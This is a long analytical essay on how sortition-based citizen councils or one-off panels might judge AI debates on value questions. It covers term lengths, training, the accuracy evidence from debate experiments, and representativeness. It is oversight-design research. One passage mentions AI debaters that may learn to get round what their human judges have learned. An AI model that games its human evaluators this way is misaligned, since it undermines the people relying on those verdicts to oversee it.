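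newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition* assigns terms on roughly this principle. Panels that review and amend bills serve for a year or more so that they can develop expertise. A one-time jury then meets for a day or two, hears arguments for and against, and votes in secret without discussion. The jury's task is much the closer of the two to judging an AI debate.

Rule-setting somewhat strengthens the case for longer service, since members who remember settling the climbing question will notice if a verdict on wingsuit jumping contradicts it. Gastil and Wright are concerned with similar trade-offs on a larger scale. But a written record of the reasons might let newcomers notice such contradictions too, and they could read it in an evening.

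Some of Owen and Smith's worries about long service apply to a debate council more than others. A debate council has no powerful committees, and each member has one vote. Its main office is the chair, and the council could draw a new chair by lot for each meeting, as Athens did. Vote-trading is possible if members know which debates are coming. A member who cares a great deal about privacy might trade their vote on the climbing question for another member's vote on surveillance. The designer can make this harder by revealing each question only when the debate begins.

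Outside pressure is a more serious problem. An interest group that wins over a new council member gains up to 180 votes, compared with ten from a member of the sort of one-off panel considered earlier. The case for short terms therefore holds up better than the case for long ones when councils judge debates instead of legislating. The remaining argument for long terms is that people may get better at judging debates with practice, perhaps over a hundred debates or more.

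### What different terms would mean

Under the rotation in the example, the council always has three intakes. Just after a change, they have served 0, 6 and 12 months, an average of six. Just before the next change, they have served 6, 12 and 18 months, an average of 12. The average over the whole cycle is nine months, so a typical member has judged about 90 debates. The two changes each year bring in 16 new citizens.

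A council with *N* seats and a term of *T* months takes in 12*N*/*T* new members a year, and its members have served for *T*/2 months on average. Both formulas assume that intakes are equal and everyone completes the term. The table compares three term lengths for a council of 24 that replaces a third of its members at each intake.

| Term | Time between changes | New members a year | Average service so far | Debates in a full term | Members still serving a year after a vote |
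|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 48 | 3 months | 60 | 0 |
| 18 months | 6 months | 16 | 9 months | 180 | 8 |
| 3 years | 12 months | 8 | 18 months | 360 | 16 |

With six-month terms, nobody who voted for a rule would still be on the council a year later to explain it. That hardly matters when the developer averages verdicts into a training signal, but a council that settles rules would depend entirely on its records. With three-year terms, two-thirds of the members would remember the decision a year later, but they would also be the least inclined to admit it was a mistake, and only eight new members a year would join to question it.

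The value of the extra experience depends on how quickly people learn. Suppose, for illustration, that judges improve over their first 20 debates and then level off. With six-month terms, members who were still learning would cast a third of all votes. That share would fall to 11 per cent with 18-month terms and to under 6 per cent with three-year terms, so most of the gain comes from the first extension. The developer might get the same gain without longer terms by having newcomers judge 20 old debates before they start, which would take less than four hours. This practice can teach people the format and the debaters' habits, but they can't learn from it whether a verdict is right.

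The number of debates a council judges matters as much as the length of its term. At 25 debates a month, the rate in the earlier example, an 18-month term covers 450 debates. A designer who wants members to stop after about 180 would have to cut the term to seven months. People in a judge pool can serve for a long time without judging much. If 240 people serve for 18 months and the organisers draw 24 of them for each of the 180 debates, each person judges 18 on average.

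Faster turnover lets more citizens take part, which Guerrero counts in favour of choosing legislators by lot. Greene reports that under his scheme people would have about a 12 per cent chance of serving at some point in their lives. A debate council cannot offer the public of a large country a comparable chance, because even with six-month terms it would take in only 480 people in ten years. So the reason to prefer a shorter term has to be its effect on the verdicts.

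The share of members replaced at each change is a separate choice from the length of the term. If all 24 members are replaced together every 18 months, the council still takes in an average of 16 people a year, but its members' average experience falls from 18 months to zero on the day of the change. Replacing eight members every six months keeps the average between 6 and 12 months, and replacing four every three months keeps it between 7.5 and 10.5 months.

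Replacing four members at a time is smoother than replacing eight, but the organisers have to run a lottery and train newcomers four times a year instead of twice, and they will struggle to balance so small an intake by age, sex, education and region. Replacing everyone at once has the advantage that newcomers can't pick up habits from sitting with their predecessors. Eight at a time seems a reasonable compromise for a council that discusses its verdicts. If members vote alone and rarely meet, there is less to lose from replacing them all at once.

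### Starting the first council

The 24 members of a new council all join on the same day, so if each served 18 months, they would all leave on the same day too. The organisers can avoid this by giving eight of them terms of six months, another eight 12 months and the rest the full 18. As each group leaves, eight newcomers replace it and serve full terms. The council reaches its normal pattern after a year. Members have served an average of three months during the first half-year, seven during the second, and nine from then on.

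The first members would therefore judge 60, 120 or 180 debates, depending on their term. A lottery should assign the terms. If the organisers asked for volunteers to leave early, people with demanding jobs or small children would probably come forward first, and the council would soon consist of those with time to spare. Holding the draw before people accept would be fairer, because each invitation could then state how long the person would serve.

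The organisers could instead lengthen the first terms to 18, 24 and 30 months, but shorter first terms look safer. Although longer terms would preserve more experience, the longest-serving founders would judge 300 debates each. They would also have no veterans to question how they worked, and they would teach their habits to every intake that joined in the meantime.

If each person who replaces a member who resigns receives a fresh 18-month term, the intakes gradually become unequal, and half the council may eventually leave at once. Replacements should instead serve out the term of the person they succeed. Gastil and Wright suggest inviting more people to orientation than there are seats, which would provide alternates who already know what the job involves. In their design, though, members can resign at any time and the size of each new intake depends on how many leave, which is easier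 for a large chamber to manage than for a council of 24.

### Who may come back

A lifetime bar on return would barely limit a standing council. If the council takes 16 people a year from a list of 2,000 willing citizens, the list would last 125 years. Twelve one-off panels a year, each with 24 members judging ten debates, would need 288 people and exhaust the same list in just under seven years. Quotas would cause shortages sooner. If young men without degrees must fill a tenth of the panel seats but make up only a twentieth of the volunteers, the organisers would run out of them in about three and a half years.

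One-off panels therefore need either a growing list or a bar that expires. Owen and Smith's rule that members miss the next session is mild, but it may be enough when each person serves briefly and a lottery decides who comes back. Someone who judges ten debates, waits three years and then judges another ten has had little chance to become a professional. The same rule would be too weak for a council, because former members would return having already judged 180 debates, and their colleagues might well defer to them.

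The organisers should also apply the bar on return across the whole programme. Otherwise a person could leave the council, join the judge pool a month later and then move to a committee that writes the questions. Former judges can reasonably go on to choose questions, as in Ostbelgien, but if people could move back and forth, the two tasks would soon stop being separate in practice. A modest equivalent of the Florentine rule about relatives would be to refuse two members from one household, since they may discuss every debate at home.

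An optional second term, as in one of Gastil and Wright's versions, weakens the lottery because keen members will tend to stay and busy ones to leave. If half of each intake stays on for a second term of the same length, people who chose to remain will hold a third of the seats at any time. They are there partly because they like judging, which the quotas don't correct for, though they may also be better judges than the people they keep out. A single fixed term avoids this problem, and members who know they can't return have no reason to seek the organisers' favour.

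Members may still hope for a job with the developer. Guerrero would make members' pay conditional on their taking no money or favours from interested parties, before or after their service. He can ask for that because he would pay them around $500,000 a year. A debate council that meets for a few hours a month could bar its members from working for an AI company during their term, and perhaps for a year afterwards. A much stricter bar would probably drive away the people most likely to understand the technology.

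## What judges learn by judging many debates

A council member who has judged 180 debates will probably follow an exchange better than a newcomer, but will also have made up their mind about questions that keep coming back. It is easy to mistake these settled opinions for expertise in judging.

A council member might have heard fifteen debates about dangerous hobbies. In the debate about the climber, when one side quotes an accident rate, she waits to see whether the other side disputes it. She also notices that nobody has answered the point that a refusal may send the climber to worse advice. These are skills she would use whichever side they helped. But around the sixth debate she also decided that adults should be free to risk their lives, and she now votes that way after a glance at the opening statements. Someone drawn by lot last week who thinks the opposite is just as qualified to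 judge whether adults should have that freedom.

Judges become quicker and more confident as they gain skill, but also as their opinions settle, so a developer who tracked only speed and confidence would record an improvement in either case.

A council member's view about freedom is likely to be more coherent if it has held up through debates on free diving and wingsuit jumping than if she formed it on the climbing case alone. Advocates of deliberation might argue that her opinion should count for more because she has considered more cases than anyone, and a considered opinion is worth more than a first reaction. But her view can be coherent and still far more permissive than the public's. She was chosen by lottery for the values she already had, so her opinion deserves no extra weight in her second year.

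### The most experienced judges so far

No debate experiment appears to have followed judges through a hundred debates to see how they change. The nearest case to a standing pool is the New York University experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which ran from February to August 2023. Nineteen people, who also served as debaters, judged 413 sessions, about 22 each on average. The questions were about short stories that the judges could not read. In 154 sessions two people argued for opposite answers, and in 96 a single human adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4 did the arguing.

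After every session the judges learned the right answer and wrote down why they had got it right or wrong. A leaderboard ranked them by their average score:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

*p* is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer, and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who assigned 90 per cent to the right answer lost 0.15 points, while one who assigned it 10 per cent lost 3.32. Over many debates, judges did best by stating exactly how confident they were.

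Judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates between people, compared with 74 per cent of the sessions with a human adviser. GPT-4 argued so poorly that its debates gave judges no advantage over a single AI adviser (78 per cent right with debate, 80 per cent with the adviser). This result is of little use for predicting how people would judge current systems.

Individual judges differed widely. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right, and the top half were right at least 90 per cent of the time. Some of this was luck, since the average judge saw only about eight human debates. The researchers fitted a statistical model to estimate how much judges differ in skill. Its estimates imply that a fairly good judge (one standard deviation above average) would get about 90 per cent of human debates right, and a fairly poor one (one standard deviation below) about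 80 per cent. For AI debates, the figures are 90 and 60 per cent. The gap is uncertain because there were only 87 AI debates, but it is a reason to take judge training seriously.

None of this shows that the judges improved with practice. The researchers did not report a comparison of early and late sessions, and their data would be poorly suited to one because the sessions differed in much more than the judges' experience. They introduced the single adviser in June and the AI debaters in July, and the group of participants changed over the months. The researchers also held group meetings to review debates that had gone wrong, but only after the participants were quite experienced at judging human debates.

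Twelve of these judges were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Their results show what practised arguers can do when they are told the right answer after each debate. A group drawn by lot might start out less accurate and have more room to improve, or it might improve less.

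Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, collected many more judgements from people who were not competitive debaters. They recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and gathered 6,476 judgements, an average of more than 200 per person, though these include sessions with a single adviser. AI systems debated questions that were again about stories the judges could not read. Judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with a single adviser. Before the main test, they spent five weeks on practice batches. To reduce learning effects, the researchers then stopped giving them feedback, so the test measures the accuracy of trained judges but not whether they would have kept improving.

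### Which mistakes training could reduce

The New York researchers reviewed the roughly two dozen human debates that judges had got wrong and labelled each with one or more causes.

| Judge's mistake | Share of wrong verdicts in human debates | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | Practice; listing each side's points before voting |
| Followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | Practice on questions with surprising answers |
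| Stopped after one round | 25% | A minimum of two rounds |
| Misread the question | 17% | Clearer wording; restating the question |
| Decided on superficial behaviour | 13% | Practice; a uniform format for both sides |
| Stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | One more round after any change |
| Gave in to rhetoric and style | 8% | Practice |

One transcript shows why it matters when a judge stops, because this judge would have chosen the wrong answer by stopping at the first opportunity. The question was why a Russian spy in a story had sold small arms to some Cubans. After the opening statements the judge put 70 per cent on the wrong answer, having overlooked a passage in the other side's case. A round later the judge apologised for missing the passage and put 60 per cent on the right answer, then 99 per cent after another round.

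After a few embarrassing mistakes, a judge might learn to wait before deciding. But if the organisers required a second round, as the researchers suggest, every newcomer would wait from the first day. The researchers' scoring formula may even have encouraged haste, because it lowered judges' scores for each extra round. Better rules can therefore give a one-off panel some of the advantage that a council might gain through experience.

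Other mistakes were outside the judges' control. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, and training the judges can't correct that omission. Khan and colleagues likewise found that weak arguments from the correct debater were the most common cause of wrong verdicts.

Overconfidence is a better target for training. When the New York judges were at least 95 per cent sure in a human debate, they were right only 88 per cent of the time, and the researchers recommend teaching future judges to state their confidence accurately. But judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were underconfident in debates, so a course that told everyone to be less sure would leave some judges worse calibrated.

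The New York judges also developed a shared habit of usually voting against a debater caught in an obvious lie, though their instructions did not tell them to punish lies heavily. This made sense when the aim was to find the truth. In value debates, a council could just as easily develop a habit of putting the burden of proof on whichever side wants the AI assistant to refuse. Members would probably regard that as good judging practice, but it would decide most close cases in favour of freedom.

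### People who judge a single debate

In the October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each of the 507 participants judged one debate or one session with a single adviser, so that one debate would not affect how they judged the next. This design excludes learning from repeated service, but it gives a useful measure of what people can do without practice.

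The questions were about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements and rated their confidence. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Among the 92 people in the basic version, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way.

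Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser instead. Their accuracy fell from 51 to 49 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. People can therefore feel better informed after talking to an AI system without being right more often, so a council member's belief that they have improved is weak evidence that they have.

We can't tell how much practice contributed to the gap between the novices' 57.6 per cent and the New York judges' 84 per cent. The New York debaters could show the judge verified quotations, the questions were different, and the judges were not typical.

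The researchers also tested whether reading a debate helps people answer another question on the same topic. Of the 89 people who read a debate about one claim and then answered a related question, 58.4 per cent were right. That is close to the result for people questioned on the debate they had read, but the researchers could not distinguish it from guessing. Even a clear effect would have shown that people learn facts about a topic, not that they become better judges. New York's researchers saw this growing knowledge as a practical problem for large programmes, because judges become familiar with topics over time and may start to answer from memory instead of from the debate.

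Even without practice, groups did better than individuals. The researchers took people who had read the same debate and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three. After the debate, a majority vote was right in 62.5 per cent of groups. A vote weighted by each person's confidence was right in 65.3 per cent, the best result in the human experiments, but that was only two more groups than the majority vote. In the three conditions the groups were drawn from, individuals were right about 59 per cent of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach the right majority verdict about 63 per cent of the time, so pooling alone is enough to explain the majority-vote result.

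Discussion did not improve accuracy in a separate condition, where 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small online groups for three to ten minutes. The share with the right answer went from 63.0 per cent before the discussion to 62.2 per cent after it, with six people switching to the right answer and seven switching away from it. But a short typed discussion among strangers is a weak test of deliberation. Members of a standing council might learn whose doubts to take seriously, though they might also learn to defer to particular members, which is less desirable.

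### Why value verdicts give no feedback

People improve at a task when they find out that they were wrong and can see why. The New York judges got this feedback after every session. An AI debate system in real use can never provide it for contested value questions, and the New York researchers warned that it might not be able to for factual questions either.

The 2026 study avoided such questions for this reason. It notes that a debate about a polarised issue might change people's minds, but that this would not show that their judgement had improved. Separate work is planned on these questions, using measures such as bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

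If organisers instead told each member how the rest of the council voted, members who want to do well would learn to vote with the majority. Telling them which verdicts the developer found useful would be worse. Showing them the results of a public survey would teach them to predict surveys, and a developer who wanted only the public's opinion could run the survey without using judges.

Feedback on how well a judge followed the argument is safer. After a value debate, each judge could write down the strongest point on each side and any point that went unanswered. A reviewer who doesn't know how the judge voted could check these notes against the transcript. For example, a judge who thinks the side arguing for refusal relied on the law, when it relied on the risk to rescuers, has made a mistake whatever one thinks about climbing. In the New York experiment, debaters similarly rated how sound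 the judge's reasoning had been.

### Training with debates that have known answers

Organisers can also train judges on questions that do have answers, then keep testing them during their service. They would first build a bank of debates on such questions, choosing subjects few citizens know about. Independent experts should check every answer, because training people on a wrong answer would be worse than not training them. No such experts checked the statements in the 2026 study, and the question itself was faulty in 13 per cent of the New York judges' wrong verdicts.

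New judges would start with perhaps 20 debates from the bank. They would state a probability after each round, as in New York, and at the end learn the answer and see the passage that should have settled it. The organisers could use the scoring formula without the penalty for extra rounds. They should include some questions on which many people hold firm but mistaken beliefs, because judges in value debates seldom start neutral. In New York, by contrast, the judge's starting probability was between 45 and 55 per cent in 91 per cent of debates. In the 2026 study, most people who began with a false belief about the general topic still got the specific question wrong after a debate, although their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent.

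Once the judges begin real work, about one debate in ten could come from the bank. Members would soon recognise a debate about exoplanets as a test and might try harder than usual. To avoid this, the organisers could put the test inside a value debate. In the climbing case, judges might vote on what the assistant should do and also estimate how likely it is that one side's accident rate is correct. The organisers can score that estimate but not the vote. They should hold back the answers to some test questions until the end of the year, to measure skill without changing it.

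On the 24-member council with 18-month terms and ten debates a month, one test debate a month gives each member 18 over a full term. That is too few to judge an individual, because chance alone could easily move the score of someone whose true accuracy is 80 per cent by 18 points in either direction. The tests are more useful for comparing the council's three intakes, which all judge the same debates. After 18 months the organisers would have 144 test verdicts from members in each six-month stage of service. A difference between stages of less than about nine points could still be luck, and that margin is somewhat wider if members differ much in ability. If members in their last six months don't do clearly better than newcomers, long terms lose their main justification.

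Test scores should be used to coach judges and improve the rules, never to remove members. Khan and colleagues cut their group from 30 to 21, keeping those who agreed with other judges and explained their answers well. This was a clever way to select judges without using the right answers, and it was reasonable for debates about stories. In a value debate, though, someone who often disagrees with the rest may hold a minority view that the lottery was meant to include. Selecting for good written explanations would also favour the better educated, which quotas exist to prevent.

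Weighting votes raises the same problem. UK AISI lists as open questions whether to give less weight to low-confidence judgements and to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The 2026 study modestly supports using confidence on factual questions. On the climbing question, a confidence-weighted vote would give extra power to people with strong convictions, whether or not they had listened, so each judge should have one vote.

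### Whether the skill carries over to value debates

No experiment seems to have tested whether people who get better at judging factual debates also get better at judging value debates. The New York researchers say debate might work differently on political and ethical issues. The lists of mistakes suggest that some skills would carry over more easily than others.

A judge can miss an argument about rescue teams in the same way as one about a story, and reading the question carefully and waiting for a reply are much the same task in both debates. Practice with factual debates should therefore help with these parts of judging value debates, particularly since many value debates contain factual disputes.

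A judge who learns from 20 puzzles that the obvious answer is often a trap may come to distrust obvious answers in general. In a value debate, however, intuitions are part of what the judge has to weigh, such as the feeling that it would be wrong to help someone plan a climb that will probably kill them. Emotional appeals can also be relevant. A debater who describes a grieving family to distract from a weak argument about a spy story deserves no credit, but the family's grief matters when deciding whether an assistant should help plan the climb. Training judges to treat every such appeal as a trick would bias them towards whichever side argued with less emotion.

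Judges' skill at estimating their own confidence carries over least well from factual questions to questions about what an assistant ought to do. A judge who reports 80 per cent confidence on factual questions should be right four times in five, but there is no such check on an 80 per cent belief that the assistant ought to help. Organisers could instead ask judges for predictions that can be checked, such as how likely they are to change their vote after another round.

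A fairly small experiment could settle much of this. Organisers would draw 200 people by lot, train half of them on debates with known answers, and have the other half read debates about values for the same amount of time, without feedback. Everyone would then judge debates about values that contain planted faults, such as a contradiction or an unanswered objection, with the same number of faults on each side. If the skill carries over, the trained judges will spot more of the faults. If training has also shifted their values, they will favour one side more than the untrained group does.

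### What a one-day course could give a panel

A six-hour course might include two hours of instruction and four hours of practice. If each practice debate takes 11 minutes to judge and five to review, there is time for 15 debates. By the end of the experiment, the average New York judge had judged about eight debates between people, plus about 14 sessions of other kinds. So a day can provide much of the practice those judges had, though not their months of arguing as debaters or the experience many brought with them.

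Forecasting provides better evidence on short courses than debate does. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported on a four-year tournament in which volunteers predicted world events. A training module of less than an hour improved the accuracy of their probabilities by 6 to 11 per cent over an untrained group. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training. The forecasters were well educated and later found out what had happened, so the result supports a short course in stating confidence more than one in weighing values. A standing council could also keep improving with practice after a one-off panel has disbanded.

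Some of what judges learn from experience can go into a handout. The New York participants' advice to one another filled about a page. They warned against trusting a debater just for being responsive, and suggested watching for arguments with few quotations. Other tips exploited GPT-4's weaknesses. For example, asking it to summarise the whole story sometimes made it reveal the right answer while arguing for the wrong one. Such tips, and a veteran's knowledge of how a particular debater behaves, go out of date when the developer changes the model. Debaters trained on the judges' verdicts may also learn to get round whatever the judges have learned.

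Long service could make some judges worse. UK AISI notes that people who check a stream of AI work in which almost everything is fine will struggle to keep paying attention. Debates are more varied than such work, but overlooking arguments was already the New York judges' most common mistake. Judges are unlikely to give the 150th debate about what an assistant may say the same care as the tenth.

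A day's training is a lot to ask of someone who will then judge ten debates in under two hours, so organisers who want trained panels will probably need to give each panel more debates. Former council members could teach the course, provided they teach only how to follow a debate and don't discuss how they used to vote. The organisers could then give the same test debates to a newly trained panel and to council members in their final months, and see how many more the council members get right.

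## How well each design represents the public over many verdicts

Training can help judges follow a debate, but on a contested value question the verdict still depends on the values of the people the lottery picked. For any single debate, a one-off panel and a standing council of the same size are equally likely to be unrepresentative. For the next debate, a new panel is drawn, while the council keeps the same members. The sampling figures below are calculations, and the figures on who accepts an invitation and who stays come from citizens' assemblies. No debate experiment has measured either.

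### One draw or many

Suppose the public would split evenly on the climbing question if everyone read the debate. The share of a 24-member panel that sides with the climber then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24), or 10.2 percentage points. About seven in ten panels would have 10 to 14 members on the climber's side, and the rest would be more lopsided.

Suppose a programme runs 120 debates in a year and all of them divide people in the same way, so that anyone who sides with the climber also sides with the free diver. A council that kept the same 24 members all year would repeat the same error in every debate, and the average of its votes would still be off by 10.2 points. Twelve monthly panels would include 288 people, whose chance leanings would largely cancel out, so the error of the yearly average would fall to 2.9 points.

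The council in the running example replaces eight members every six months. If the year starts on the day of a change, four intakes serve during it. The oldest leaves halfway through and casts a sixth of the votes, the two middle intakes cast a third each, and the newest casts a sixth. Because the organisers draw each intake separately, the variances add up:

variance of the yearly average = (0.25 / 8) × (1/36 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/36) = 0.0087

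A year of rotation reduces the error to 9.3 points, a drop of less than a tenth. Over three years, eight intakes serve, casting 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 eighteenths of the votes, and the error falls to 6.7 points. The table also includes a pool of 240 judges, renewed every year, from which the organisers draw 24 for each debate.

| Design | People serving in one year | Error on one debate | Error of a one-year average | Error of a three-year average |
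|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council with fixed members | 24 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Council in the running example | 32 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Judge pool | 240 | 10.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Monthly one-off panels | 288 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The rotating council would need more than 17 years to match what monthly panels achieve in one year. Shorter terms help. A council with six-month terms that replaced eight members every two months would reach 6.7 points within a year. The judge pool does almost as well as the panels, although its members serve for a year.

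These figures overstate the gap when the debates cover different subjects, because a member who sides with the climber may still want an assistant to refuse to help an employer monitor staff. If the correlation between a person's votes on any two debates is 0.3, the fixed council's error over the year falls to 5.6 points and the monthly panels' to 1.8. With no correlation, both errors would be 0.9 points. A developer can estimate how much a council's membership matters by checking how well members' votes on one debate predict their votes on others.

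Quotas reduce chance error only as far as the quota characteristics predict opinion. If age, sex, education and region together explained a tenth of the variation in views about the climb, ideal quotas would lower the error on one debate from 10.2 points to 9.7.

### When only the majority counts

A rule depends on which side has more votes, however narrow the margin. Suppose 55 per cent of the public would side with the climber. A 25-seat panel, which avoids ties, would have a majority against the climber about 31 per cent of the time. That majority would be wrong only in that the whole public would have decided differently. The risk falls to 15 per cent if the public splits 60 to 40, and to 2 per cent at 70 to 30.

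If twelve such panels each judged ten debates with the 55 to 45 division, three or four panels would typically have the wrong majority, and about 37 of the 120 verdicts would be wrong. A fixed council has the same expected number of wrong verdicts, but the actual number would be either 0 or 120. A rotating council's wrong verdicts come in runs, because two-thirds of its members stay on after each change.

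A defender of the council can reply that consistency matters when verdicts settle rules. Two panels asked the same question would reach opposite verdicts 42 per cent of the time. If one panel lets the assistant plan a solo climb and the next forbids it to plan a free dive, users can't identify or dispute the principle it is following. A council that is more permissive than the public at least produces a single policy that critics can identify and ask the council to change.

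This argument is good when the debates raise the same issue. But the council's lean also affects rules on gambling, diets and recreational drugs, which don't need to match the rule on climbing. If 20 such rules all divided the public 55 to 45 along the same line, separate panels would get about six wrong. A fixed council would get either none or all 20 wrong, and if it got all 20 wrong, people who hold the majority view would lose every time.

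Written rules can also provide much of the consistency without a council. A rule still depends on which panel wrote it, but a larger vote reduces that dependence. If three panels of 25 judge the question separately and the developer pools their 75 votes, the risk of the wrong majority falls from 31 to 19 per cent. With twelve panels, it is about 4 per cent. Twelve panels would be excessive for a routine debate but reasonable for a rule that will govern millions of conversations.

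Requiring 17 votes out of 25 would cut the chance of adopting the wrong rule to under 2 per cent, but about 85 per cent of panels would then reach no verdict. The developer would need a default for those cases, and whoever chose it would decide most of the close questions.

### Representing small groups over time

If a group makes up one in 24 of the public, a plain lottery would leave it with no member on 36 per cent of 24-member panels. The council in the running example seats 32 people over a year, and there is a 26 per cent chance that none of them comes from the group. Twelve monthly panels would together include twelve members of the group on average.

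Organisers can plan representation across successive panels instead of leaving it to chance. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives the example of a population divided into four groups that make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the whole. A panel of four should give two seats to the largest group and one to the next. Only one of the two small groups can have the last seat, but over two panels each can have it once.

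Real populations don't divide neatly into four groups. Six characteristics with three values each give 729 combinations, far more than a panel has seats. Kalaycı and Micha therefore assume that organisers can measure how different any two people are and treat the result as a distance. In a population of *n*, any group of at least *q* × *n*/*k* people should have *q* representatives on a panel of *k*. A panel member counts as a representative if their distance from someone in the group is at most β times the greatest distance between any two group members. A smaller β gives a stronger guarantee.

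Their simplest method selects the members of every panel at once and then divides them among the panels. For twelve panels of 24, it would choose 288 people who together represent the public, sort them into 24 clusters of twelve similar people, and give each panel one person from every cluster. Everyone in the population has the same chance of selection. Kalaycı and Micha prove that β is at most 6 for the 288 people together and at most 26 for each panel. The bound of 26 is a weak guarantee, because it allows a representative to be 26 times as far from a group as its members are from one another. Both bounds describe worst cases, and real panels may do much better, but the paper reports no trials with real volunteers.

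Ideally, the combined membership of the panels held so far should also be representative, in case the programme stops early or someone reviews it halfway through. Kalaycı and Micha can guarantee this along with representation on each panel, but only under a weaker standard, in which every large enough group gets one representative, and with a bound that grows like 4 to the power of the number of panels. For twelve panels, the bound is nearly 17 million, so the guarantee has no practical value. Without any guarantee for individual panels, the bound for the combined membership is 19, however many panels there are.

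A developer who averages verdicts could accept that trade, because a group left out in March is still represented in April. The trade is much less acceptable when each panel settles a rule. If a religious minority had no seat on the panel that decided what an assistant may say about refusing blood transfusions, its members gain little from a seat on the gambling panel a month later.

The method fits one-off panels better than a council. Kalaycı and Micha assume that nobody serves on two panels and that the organisers know in advance how many panels there will be and how large. If a council continues indefinitely, the organisers can't know the number of panels in advance. They could treat each intake of eight as a small panel, but the council always consists of the last three intakes, so every three consecutive intakes would together have to be representative. Kalaycı and Micha leave open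 whether an algorithm can guarantee this.

They also found that when the size of a representative pool of judges is not a multiple of the panel size, a panel that represents the pool well may still leave a third of the population without a representative. A pool of 240 divides evenly into panels of 24, but one of 250 doesn't.

### Who accepts the invitation

Everything so far assumes that the people chosen agree to serve. In Ostbelgien, about 10 per cent of those invited accept. The International Observatory on Participatory Democracy, a network of cities, calls this a high rate for this kind of exercise. Elsewhere, rates of 2 to 5 per cent are common. *Bürgerdialog* (2025) reports the regional parliament's announcement that it had drawn about 2,000 residents to invite to the seventh assembly. If a tenth accepted, the organisers would have had about 200 volunteers for at most 50 seats.

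The 10 per cent figure doesn't separate long service from short. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Das Ostbelgische Modell* describes a council that meets monthly for 18 months and assemblies that need as few as three sessions within three months. No organiser appears to have published acceptance rates for both, or to have randomly offered similar people either a short or a long term. Fewer people would probably agree to 18 months of judging than to two hours, and those who agreed to the longer term would probably have more free time and stronger opinions about AI.

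Ostbelgien's council members also volunteer twice, first for an assembly and then for the council, so differences in willingness to serve can compound. Suppose the public is evenly split, but 12 per cent of people who favour personal freedom accept an invitation, against 8 per cent of those who favour caution. Then 60 per cent of the volunteers favour freedom. If the same three-to-two difference applies when former assembly members decide whether to join the council, the share rises to 69 per cent. Quotas on age or education would correct this only if the more willing people differed from the rest in age or education.

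The error from relying on volunteers does not average out, however many panels the organisers draw. If volunteers are five points more permissive than the public under both designs, the typical error over a year, from chance and volunteering together, is 5.8 points for monthly panels and 10.6 for the rotating council. After three years the panels' error is still 5.3 points, nearly all of it due to volunteering. Once organisers have run a dozen panels, they should try to persuade reluctant people to serve before adding more panels.

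A council can spend more on each recruit because it needs fewer of them. In the running example, it needs 16 new members a year, while monthly panels need 288. An organiser with a fixed budget could visit the council's invitees at home, pay for childcare and talk to employers, but couldn't afford to do any of this for every panel member. If this support brought in people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation, it might offset some of the harm done by the longer commitment.

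### Who stays

The organisers of Ostbelgien's third assembly, on housing, drew 30 people because earlier assemblies had lost members. Gebauer, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Beobachtungsbericht zur dritten Bürgerversammlung des Permanenten Bürgerdialogs in Ostbelgien*, counted 27 people at the first meeting and 26, 23, 17, 21 and 18 at the next five. The third and fourth meetings took place online because of the pandemic, and one member felt unable to manage the online format. By the fifth meeting, the small group working on the role of the municipalities had no members left, so it produced no specific recommendations.

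However, few of the absent members had quit. People who missed a meeting because of illness or a scheduling conflict usually came back, and fewer left altogether than in earlier assemblies. Gebauer and colleagues attribute this partly to a facilitator who gave members time to get to know each other, and partly to one member who kept in touch with the younger ones between meetings. They suggest a mentoring scheme so that retention does not depend on one person.

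A debate council with this attendance pattern would rarely hear a case with all 24 members present. If only 18 vote, the chance error on a single debate rises from 10.2 to 11.8 points. Absences would matter more if the same kinds of people kept missing meetings, so the organisers should record who was present for each verdict. Attendance also doesn't guarantee that everyone can speak freely. In the housing assembly, repeated remarks about immigrants taking advantage of social housing made members from immigrant families visibly uncomfortable.

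There seems to be no published count of members who left Ostbelgien's permanent council early, so the council offers less evidence about long service than might be expected. Velghe and colleagues say only that a healthy circulation of members took some time to develop and that the pandemic made attendance harder.

The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, which considered abortion, ageing, climate change and other subjects, shows how much the membership of a long-running assembly can change. It had 99 citizen members and a chair. By January 2018, about 15 months after the first meeting, the organisers had replaced 53 members, according to the Assembly's *Selection of Members*, so 152 people in total had held the 99 seats. Twenty of the 53 had agreed to take part but never attended a meeting. Most of the rest left for personal reasons such as illness or a new job.

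Not counting people who never attended, the assembly lost 33 members in those 15 months, equal to a third of its seats. At that rate, a 24-member debate council would lose about ten people during an 18-month term, besides those scheduled to leave. That estimate is probably too high, because the Irish members gave up whole weekends and a debate council would meet for a few hours a month. Turnover would slightly reduce the council's chance error by bringing in more people, but it could make the council less representative if those who leave differ from those who stay in ways the replacements don't make up for.

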